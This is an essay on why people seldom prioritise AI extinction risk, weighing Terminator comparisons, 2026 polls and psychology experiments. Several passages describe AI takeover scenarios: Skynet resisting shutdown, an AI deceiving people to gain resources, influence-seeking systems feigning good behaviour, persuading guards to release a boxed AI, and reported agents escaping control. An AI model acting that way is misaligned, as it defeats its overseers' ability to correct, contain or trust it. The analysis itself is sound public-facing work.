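# Why the public rarely acts on abstract existential risks, and whether Terminator-style stories help

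## The dispute over comparing AI risk to The Terminator

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Examples include nuclear war, a large asteroid impact and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Many people tell pollsters that such a catastrophe could happen, yet few treat it as a priority. A common explanation is that the danger is too abstract, and people often try to remedy this by telling a story about it. For AI, the story most people know is *The Terminator*, and people who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to use it.

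A risk is abstract here when it has no precedent, no named victims, no visible cause and no predictable date. Asteroids and nuclear war are less abstract than some other existential risks, because astronomers can photograph an asteroid and calculate its path, and atomic bombs have already destroyed two cities. The risk from AI meets all four conditions. No AI has ever taken over a society, the victims would be people in general, a system with dangerous goals looks like any other software, and forecasts of when it might happen differ widely.

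Whether a story helps depends on what it is supposed to change: belief that a risk is real, worry about it, the priority a person gives it, support for a policy, or action such as voting or donating. A message can change one of these without changing the others. In R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), for example, the columnist Steven Greenhut called his own dealings with an AI agent "downright creepy" and said a British group's count of 1,664 loss-of-control incidents in 2026 read like a scene from *The Terminator*. He still opposed new AI laws because he thought legislators had no hope of controlling such complex systems.

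The stories come in three kinds. One is the film reference, which names a known work of fiction to explain a real risk. In 2025 the US Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI, objected to seizing private land "to link the future Skynet", the AI in the Terminator films. Her other complaint, according to FOX 13 News' *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*, was about factory jobs in her district. A politician can therefore use the film's terms without discussing extinction.

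An invented scenario is a concrete story written to show how a real risk could unfold. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI until one day military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

An incident story is an account of a real event, told to make a larger risk believable. Senator Bernie Sanders appealed to such stories in an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He wrote that almost every day brought a new story of the companies losing control of their technology, and he urged them to pause (Obeidallah, 2026, *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity*).

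### What happens in the films

*The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) are time-travel action films, and most of their running time goes to androids and the people they hunt. Skynet, the AI that sends the androids, stays almost entirely offscreen. It is a military system that starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. A few people survive and organise a resistance. Skynet then sends an android, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born, and the resistance sends a fighter to protect her. In the sequel, a more advanced android hunts the leader as a boy, while a reprogrammed copy of the original android guards him. The boy and his mother, Sarah Connor, set out to stop anyone from creating Skynet.

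The dispute depends largely on a few lines of dialogue about why Skynet attacks. In the first film, a resistance fighter explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the sequel's longer account, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from humans and learns at a "geometric rate". It becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fires its missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

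*The case for Terminator analogies*, an April 2022 essay in the journalist Matt Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, points out a difference between the first two Terminator films. In the first, Skynet reasons that people are a threat, while in the second people actually do threaten it.

### Why advocates rejected the comparison

In March 2021 Yglesias interviewed Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, on the podcast *The Weeds*. He played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper replied that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*. She said films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem, because anyone who pictures that will find the whole subject ridiculous. The exchange is known in this debate mainly because skluug, a pseudonymous author, quoted it in a March 2022 post titled *AI Risk Is Like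 Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good.

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author, had made a different complaint in a 2016 TED talk. He said that popular caricature turns the concern into a fear of "armies of malicious robots". According to Digitalcast's transcript, he argued that the machines would not turn malevolent on their own, but might be so competent that a slight divergence between their goals and ours could destroy us. He compared this to how people treat ants. People do not hate ants and sometimes step around them, but a builder who needs the site will kill the colony without a second thought. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, noted that Harris also complained in the talk that most people cannot "marshal an appropriate emotional response" to the danger. The two complaints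 are in some tension, because the robot armies, though inaccurate, are the one version of the danger that already provokes an emotional response in a general audience.

Harris returned to the subject in a 2018 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript. Harris called the Terminator scenario a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky said that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, and that nobody serious thinks a computer will spontaneously acquire a desire to hurt people. Journalists still use the comparison, as in Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'*, an October 2026 interview with an AI specialist.

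Yudkowsky instead fears instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to call for the same intermediate steps. His usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Deceiving people would help it do that, even though it has no built-in drive to deceive, because people will give it more resources if they think it is friendly. Deception would help with almost any other goal for the same reason.

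Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, objected to the comparison for a different reason in an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Drawing on Christiano's scenarios, he argued that people would lose control by relying more and more on AI systems, without any war against robots.

The critics had different objections. Harris and Yudkowsky thought the films got the motive wrong, and Matthews thought they got the catastrophe wrong. Piper's objection was mostly about listeners, and it could be correct even if the films were completely accurate.

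### skluug's argument

The post starts from two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share human goals. skluug offers no forecast and needs none, since the first premise is only that this might happen. The second matters because a powerful AI would not be a threat if it wanted what people want. skluug argues that both premises are plausible to almost anyone, which is why screenwriters keep using them, and that they are also the reasons to take the real risk seriously. A listener who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* has therefore understood the main idea, and answering "no" tells that listener to discard it.

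These premises show only that an attack is possible, since a powerful machine with odd goals might leave people alone. The most original point in skluug's post is that the films explain why a difference in goals leads to an attack, and that the critics had misremembered the explanation. Nobody in either film says that Skynet hates people. It attacks because it sees them as a threat, and in the sequel because they are trying to switch it off. This is instrumental convergence, since a system that has been shut down cannot achieve any goal. skluug suspects that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine character compares humanity to a plague. The computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is closer to Skynet. It turns on its crew once they discuss disconnecting it, because disconnection would endanger the mission. *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, an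 explainer on AI safety, gives the same reading of such films in general, which is that when a fictional AI tries to take over the world, the takeover is usually a means to some other end.

The film's dialogue shows that skluug is right about motive. Matthews's article described Skynet as something people deliberately built to slaughter other people. A commenter under the post, apparently Matthews, admitted to not having seen the film in a while.

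The film fits what Harris said less closely than skluug suggests. Harris was describing indifference, like that of a builder who kills ants because they are in the way, whereas Skynet acts in self-defence. Both cases are instrumental, but the film shows only self-defence, so a viewer could easily conclude that an AI is safe as long as nobody provokes it.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that the plot, in which a cyborg travels through time to kill a woman because of a son she has not yet had, is absurd. skluug agrees but thinks this doesn't matter, because people who ask whether AI risk is like *Terminator* are asking about machines exterminating humanity, not about time travel. Yglesias is less confident that listeners separate the two. People who saw the films once, twenty years ago, remember Schwarzenegger in a leather jacket getting into fights, and anyone who tells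 them that AI risk is like *Terminator* will sound like an idiot. Yglesias would still use the comparison, but would specify which part applies. A safety researcher who is asked at a party whether the work is "like the Terminator" could answer "basically", rule out androids with shotguns, and describe the system that was supposed to defend a country against threats and decided that humanity was the threat.

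Another objection is that people and machines in the films fight on fairly even terms, and people can win. Many of those who worry about AI expect no such contest, because they have in mind a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky used to illustrate the gap with a game in which he played an AI locked in a box, communicating by text chat, and another person played a guard determined not to release it. Two guards who had been sure that nothing could persuade them reported afterwards that they had let him out. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a clever human can manage that, nobody should count on containing something cleverer. Skynet never does anything especially ingenious, and skluug's explanation is that there would be no film if humans stood no chance. The reply to the objection is that this makes AI risk "worse than Terminator", which is a poor reason to tell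 people that the two are unlike.

That answers the objection about the size of the danger, but does not address what viewers learn about the remedy. In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, the columnist Rich Lowry opened *Will AI destroy humanity?* (The Daily News, 2026) with Skynet. Lowry argued that people who have seen how that film ends are unlikely to give an AI control of nuclear weapons, and counted this as a reason to find such scenarios implausible. He added that an AI without a body could presumably be "unplugged or contained", even though he noted in brackets that Skynet attacked after people tried to deactivate it. Yglesias takes nearly the opposite lesson from the series. Sarah Connor tries to destroy the research behind Skynet, but the third film shows that she only delayed it, because rival armies will go on building such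 systems. On his reading, that leaves the hard technical job of making a safe one.

The most substantive objection to the comparison is that many researchers do not expect a single AI system to seize power suddenly. Christiano disputes that picture in *What failure looks like* and describes two other routes to catastrophe.

In one scenario, AI makes institutions very good at improving whatever is easy to measure. Police forces, for instance, reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. People grow richer for a while, argue about whether anything is wrong, and slowly lose the ability to steer society. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so helps them gain it. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures from which people cannot recover.

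skluug's reply is that the second route is not so far from Skynet. Matthews had taken "influence" to mean persuading people. In a comment that skluug quotes, Christiano corrected this: control of the military was a central example, and that scenario "really is more like Terminator". Christiano also wrote in the original piece that if AI improves fast enough, his expectations come closer to the stereotype. The reply leaves the first route untouched. It contains no Skynet, no attack and perhaps no single moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A public that has learned to watch for Skynet could live through it without noticing. For that kind of catastrophe the comparison really is misleading, and skluug concedes that some researchers think other kinds of failure more likely than the one in the film.

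In skluug's view, most of the denials are really motivated by a fear of sounding crazy. As the post reconstructs the reasoning, people find the plot silly, so advocates say AI risk is different to keep it from seeming silly too. Piper preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, and skluug attributed this preference, in a forum comment, to a wish not to sound like science fiction. The fear has some basis, since The Week's column *Artificial intelligence is silly* mocked technology executives' worries as a "ludicrous Terminator scenario".

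skluug has two answers. One is that the denial is dishonest, since a speaker should care first about whether a statement is true. This is too strong. Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, and a speaker with thirty seconds who chooses to stress the differences has not lied. The other answer is that the denial defeats itself. People find the plot silly largely because it has an AI exterminating humanity, and that is the very thing the advocate is about to describe. An audience that hears "it's not like *Terminator*", followed by something that sounds just like *Terminator*, will suspect that it has misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something. Better, skluug thinks, to admit that it sounds crazy, with good humour, and carry on. This may well be sound advice, but it is a prediction about how audiences react. The post has no data on that, and skluug claims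 no relevant expertise.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the argument mixes three questions that need different kinds of evidence. One is whether the comparison is accurate. That depends on what happens in the films and how an AI catastrophe would unfold, and surveys of viewers provide no evidence about either. Based on the material above, the comparison is fair about motive and poor about the fighting. How well it fits the course of events depends on which catastrophe one expects.

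Two separate questions are whether the comparison makes people dismiss the risk and whether it raises concern or support for action. Only studies of audiences can settle them. The anecdotes conflict. Piper thought the film made people laugh the subject off. Yglesias quotes a BBC article in which researchers who see no danger complain that such films frighten the public for no reason, and he concludes that advocates should treat the complaint as a recommendation of the films. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that asteroid films helped win support for asteroid defence. Piper and the unworried researchers could both be right if the film amuses some people and alarms others, or if it raises worry but does nothing for policy. Yglesias was not sure that persuading the mass public matters much.

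In practice, the two positions differ less than the titles of these essays suggest. Listeners often bring up the film themselves, as Yglesias did with Piper, and the advocate then has to say either "no, it's different" or "yes, apart from the androids". The explanation that follows is much the same either way. A study could randomly assign people to hear one answer, the other, or no mention of the film, then compare the groups on belief in the risk, worry about it, the priority they give it, policy support and action.

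## Opinion polls on belief, worry and priority

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters. 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, combined the two answers and found that a quarter of all voters think extinction from AI is likely but don't name AI as a top-two issue.

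If 27% of voters think AI will probably kill everyone, and 25% think so without ranking AI as a top issue, only about 2% do both. That means about one in fourteen of those who think extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The difference is small, and rounding in the published figures could account for all of it. Most of the 6% who ranked AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had something else in mind.

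Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, think the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect of AI in their own lives. They cite automation, which voters opposed banning in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain also recalled that polls gave little sign of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to raise the salience of AI, meaning how high people rank it among the problems that matter to them. The automation answers fit this explanation, but they concern jobs, which people can lose one at a time, so voters can see some of the harm early in a way they could not with extinction.

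Fewer than 27% may also seriously believe it, since saying "yes" to a pollster takes no effort. In a 2023 YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 70% said so of nuclear weapons, and 25% said so of an alien invasion. The wording differs from The Argument's, so readers cannot simply subtract the alien figure from the AI one. Still, the alien figure suggests that many answers of this kind must be fairly casual. Choosing two top issues is harder because each choice pushes out another, so part of the gap between belief and priority may come from comparing an easy question with a hard one.

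### The warnings of September 2026

The Argument's poll ended before a series of public warnings from inside the AI industry. Reports of AI agents escaping control had already circulated over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". He claimed that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it, while President Trump played down the danger.

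The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Politico described these three groups together as about two thirds. Landymore reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

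CBS News asked a milder question in a poll published on 18 September, and most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). That could include an AI agent emptying somebody's bank account, so the result is weak evidence of worry about extinction. It does show widespread fear of an AI acting without human instructions, as in the Terminator films.

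Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults interviewed on 24–27 September were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When asked to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm, which is closer to the Skynet scenario.

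### How wording changes the share who look worried

A journalist could truthfully report from the same Politico results that 17% of Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, that 37% see at least a significant risk, or that 63% see at least a moderate one. These figures differ only in where on the scale the count starts, and the highest makes the best headline.

The same opinion can count as a "no" in one poll and as worry in two others. Someone who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% would probably tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. On Politico's scale, the same person might choose "moderate" or even "significant", since most people would not board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. They could also easily tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned about systems that "could potentially" threaten human survival.

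Answers also depend on the period people have in mind. Suppose someone believes there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% over ten years, 40% over fifty and 63% over a hundred. A pollster who asked about the next decade would record this person as thinking a catastrophe unlikely, and one who asked about the next century would record them as thinking it likely. The Express Tribune describes the Politico result as a risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, which leaves the date open. People can consistently expect a catastrophe eventually and still vote on immediate concerns such as rent.

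Questions about concern are also ambiguous. YouGov has asked people how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity. Some respondents will report how much they worry, given how likely they think this is. Others will report how bad it would be, so a person who thinks it almost impossible can still truthfully answer "very concerned".

The Argument's 27% in early June and Politico's 63% in September are not evidence that belief more than doubled over the summer, because The Argument polled registered voters while Public First polled adults, and "likely" is a stronger claim than "moderate". The warnings may have raised belief a great deal, a little or not at all. Finding out would have required asking comparable samples the same question before and after the warnings.

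### Change since 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys capture a single moment. One exception is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which tracks concern about extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

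Three years ago, the political divide on this question was tiny and in the opposite direction. The gap is now 17 points, entirely because liberals changed their minds. Two poll results three years apart cannot show when they did so, and therefore cannot establish that Trump's dismissal of the warnings caused the divide. The change may have begun long before September. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) had already described a rise in worry about AI over several years of Pew Research Center surveys, with concern among young adults still climbing and job loss a growing part of it.

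Other polls show a smaller partisan divide, or none. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. These results do not refute YouGov's. General concern about AI covers jobs, discrimination and other issues, and people who agree about those may differ about extinction.

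Quinnipiac polled Americans about AI in both March and September, which allows a comparison over a shorter period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that concern about the technology already exceeded excitement in March. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had changed little by September, when it was 53%. The alarming news in between seems to have had little effect on this judgement. But a question about daily life may be a poor measure of how people respond to a warning about extinction, since a person can find AI useful at work and still fear where it leads.

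Even one firm's figures can mislead when the question wording changes. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That share is lower than YouGov's September figures for AI among both liberals and conservatives, even though anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should logically also worry that a technology will. The warnings came between the two surveys and may explain some of the difference. People also probably react more strongly to a named danger than to a general category that includes it, which would be a small example of abstraction lowering worry.

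### Support for policies

Support for regulating AI is higher than belief in extinction from AI on almost any question wording. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

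People want rules even for everyday risks, such as those from lifts and restaurants, so they do not need to expect extinction to support standards for AI. This helps explain why that support can be so broad while opinion on the size of the danger is divided. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, offered voters several sets of options. Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were included, and preferred them both to a ban and to no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The group has an interest in that result, but Quinnipiac's figure is consistent with it.

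Opinion on halting development is less settled, and depends heavily on the alternatives offered:

- Just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, in an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk.
- In the Politico poll 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.
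- Quinnipiac offered four options. Of these, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

A plausible explanation for the different results is that many people who would accept a pause over full speed ahead want something in between, and say so when a poll gives them that option. A sudden loss of enthusiasm for a pause is unlikely, because the last two polls were less than two weeks apart. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

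Politicians have little reason to adopt a popular policy if its supporters vote on other issues. A senator who ignores the 86% of the public who support safety standards may lose no votes if those people choose candidates based on grocery prices. Priority is therefore the more important number for anyone who hopes public opinion will lead to laws.

### Priority in the 2026 midterm elections

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The question comes with no list of issues, so respondents have to think of AI themselves. The closest category in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the advancement of computers and technology, drew less than 0.5% of answers from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September, or ten people in a sample of a thousand. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and someone who fears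 losing a job to it might well answer "unemployment", so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

Prompting makes a large difference to how many people name AI as a priority. When AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October which issues were among the most important for their vote, 35% included AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports this result alongside higher shares for the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). These percentages add up to far more than 100, so people could name several issues and did not have to leave out the economy to include AI. AI's share is thus about 1% when people have to volunteer a single problem, 6% when they may name two issues, and 35% when they can include as many as they like. None of these figures is the only correct measure of priority, but the stricter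 questions are better guides to what happens when concerns compete.

*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities. In NBC's exit polls on 3 November, voters said the economy concerned them most, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

It is hard to say with confidence whether the gap has narrowed since The Argument's poll, because no pollster appears to have repeated its question about the top two issues. The best substitute is Gallup's open question, but the rise there from under half a percent to 1% could come from a handful of respondents. AP-NORC's 35% is large enough to suggest that AI has become an ordinary election issue for many people, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and it covers AI in general, including jobs and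 electricity bills. Nothing in these figures indicates that extinction risk itself has become a priority for more than a small minority.

Votes are also a crude measure of how much people care about AI, because neither party had a clear lead on the issue. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party would do a good job. A voter who was terrified of AI but saw no difference between the candidates on AI would have had to decide on another issue.

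Opinion is different on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities of midterm voters told exit pollsters that they opposed data centres in their communities. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that once AI "acquires a physical address", it faces a test of public acceptance.

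This is partly good evidence that people respond to concrete things, since a data centre has a location, a builder and often a council that can refuse permission. But a data centre also differs from extinction in other ways. Its harms are near and fall on particular people, and neighbours have a realistic chance of stopping the project. Many of them may object to the noise or electricity demand and have no opinion about AI taking over the world. A campaign against a data centre could therefore succeed without anyone in it becoming more worried about existential risk.

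### Why polls cannot settle the question about stories

People can give the same poll answer for unrelated reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry about AI was that it would take jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. The 8 in 10 people who told AP-NORC that AI should stay under human control may include many who share that worry and many who fear Skynet.

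Clearer Thinking's researchers tried to predict people's concern about AI from demographic characteristics, but their model explained only 8% of the variation. Being a woman and being spiritual had some predictive power, but not much. Most of the difference between people comes from something that pollsters' standard background questions miss. It could be temperament, a film, a friend who works in technology or a bad experience with a chatbot.

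Even a strong pattern in a poll does not establish its cause. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Using the tools may have impressed people with what AI can do, or people who follow technology closely may have been more likely both to try the tools and to have heard the warnings. Surveys of science fiction viewers have the same problem, because people choose what they watch.

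The September warnings come closest to a test of a message in these polls, because a real person resigned over a fear of extinction and newspapers reported it. Public First began its interviews within days, but it had no comparison group that had missed the news. People who had heard about the resignation had also heard about Amodei's essay and Musk's and Altman's support for it, and many had heard reports over the summer about AI agents out of control. These polls therefore cannot separate any effect of the resignation story from the effects of the other news.

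## Experiments on how people judge very large, unfamiliar harms

Polls show that people give extinction a low priority, but not why. Experiments can help explain this, because researchers can change one feature of a question, keep everything else the same, and see how the answers change. Psychologists have proposed that people barely respond to numbers, care more about one person than about many, judge dangers by the examples they remember, feel little about distant events, and underestimate compound growth. Most of the classic experiments are about birds, hungry children or small bets, and only a few are about human extinction.

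### Insensitivity to numbers

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value something about the same however much of it is at stake. The best-known demonstration came out of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, after which Exxon faced claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. The authorities were likely to price that damage by asking people in surveys what they would pay to prevent it, so Exxon hired a team of economists to test whether such surveys work.

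*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 people in two shopping malls in Georgia about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Wire-net covers would keep the birds out, and respondents wrote down how much their household would pay for the covers through higher prices. Three groups of about 400 people each read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average amounts, which psychologists have quoted ever since, were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Desvousges later said the three groups gave "essentially the same answer".

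| Birds saved | Payment if it rose in proportion | Average payment stated |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $800 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $8,000 | $88 |

A sensible person need not match the middle column, because few households can spend $8,000 on ducks and the first thousand birds may well matter more than the hundredth thousand. Economists therefore use a less demanding measure called scope elasticity. If payment is proportional to Nᵉ, where N is the number of birds, then e is the elasticity. When e = 1, payment rises in proportion to the number of birds, and when e = 0, the number makes no difference. Between the first and last rows of the table, e is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(100), or about 0.02. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reports that other economists have suggested 0.2 or 0.5 as an adequate response. For a hundred times as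 many birds, people would pay about two and a half times as much at 0.2 and ten times as much at 0.5, whereas the amount the mall shoppers would pay rose by only 10%.

Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, since it made the surveys look useless. Desvousges wrote in 2010 that he had expected the survey to pass and was surprised when it failed, and his colleague Kevin Boyle wrote that Exxon did not influence the design. The study has other weaknesses. The team discarded 29% of the answers, mostly from people who named no figure or rejected the exercise. Respondents were also told what share of all the birds was at risk, and even 200,000 was only about 2%. Some may have reasonably concluded that the species would be fine in every version.

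Later studies found less extreme results. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent an oil spill in the Arctic. Each person read about a spill of one of four sizes. On average, people offered 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one. That was the only statistically clear difference between any two sizes, although the response to size became clearer once the economists accounted for factors such as how likely respondents thought the prevention was to work. Ojea and Loureiro (2011) pooled surveys about biodiversity and found that, overall, the amounts people offered depended on how much was at stake, although the result varied with how the surveys measured the amount at stake.

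Part of the problem is that each respondent sees only one number. Someone who reads that 20,000 birds will die can't tell whether that is a lot. Boyle pointed out that shoppers compare alternatives side by side, and that surveys which let people compare amounts tend to find more sensitivity to those amounts. But pollsters usually ask about extinction on its own, just as the mall survey gave each person a single number of birds.

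So people are rarely indifferent to numbers, but they often respond to them weakly. That weakness would be enough to matter for existential risk. With an elasticity of 0.2, a disaster that kills 8 billion people would cause only about six times as much concern as one that kills a million. This is an illustration, since nobody has measured elasticity over such a range.

The psychologist Paul Slovic has made a stronger claim, which he calls psychic numbing: compassion can fall, not just level off, as the number of victims rises. Slovic and his co-authors wrote in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) that willingness to donate often decreases as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, also found a negative effect of group size. But a typical experiment compares one sick child with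 a group of eight, which provides little evidence on whether people feel less for 8 billion than for 8 million. The effect is not reliable even for small groups. When researchers repeated one of the standard comparisons with 1,835 Americans, hypothetical donations were about the same for a single child and a group of eight.

People respond to proportions as well as totals, so ten deaths in a village of 200 cause much more alarm than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Extinction would kill 100% of people, so it would provoke the strongest response if proportions dominated people's reactions.

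### One identified victim

In 1987, strangers sent more than $700,000 to help "Baby Jessica", a child who had fallen into a well in Texas. This is an example of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more to one described person than to a number of people. The best-known evidence for the effect comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006).

Researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre and paid each $5 to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of a little girl with a short description of her, and others gave facts about hunger in Africa. People who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the facts gave $1.17.

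Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about the effect, with Baby Jessica as the example. After the lesson, people gave $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson had made them less generous to the girl but no more generous to the statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought can suppress sympathy for one person but cannot create sympathy for a statistic. That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to raise concern about extinction through careful argument.

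The experiment had only about thirty people in each of its four groups. Participants who saw the girl were supposed to have given more because they felt more strongly, but their ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt were not significantly higher than those of the other participants.

Later estimates of the effect are close to zero. A meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect looked more reliable for a single photographed child in poverty, the case Small and colleagues had tested. But a team led by Maier repeated their experiment in 2024, and FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the attempt as failed in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*. The estimated effect was zero, and the margin of error ruled out anything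 above 0.3% of the variation. Maier's team also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and lowered the estimated average correlation to 0.002.

Other experiments suggest that the original idea may have gone wrong in assuming that people who feel more will do more. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a 2024 series of experiments, found that identifying a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to donate. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in donations, support for policies or volunteering. None of these experiments involved AI, so stories about people harmed by AI need to be tested separately.

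### Remembered examples and personal experience

Availability is the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with lists of 39 names. Some lists contained 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and others contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. The researchers asked 99 people who had each heard a list whether it had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names, which are easier to remember.

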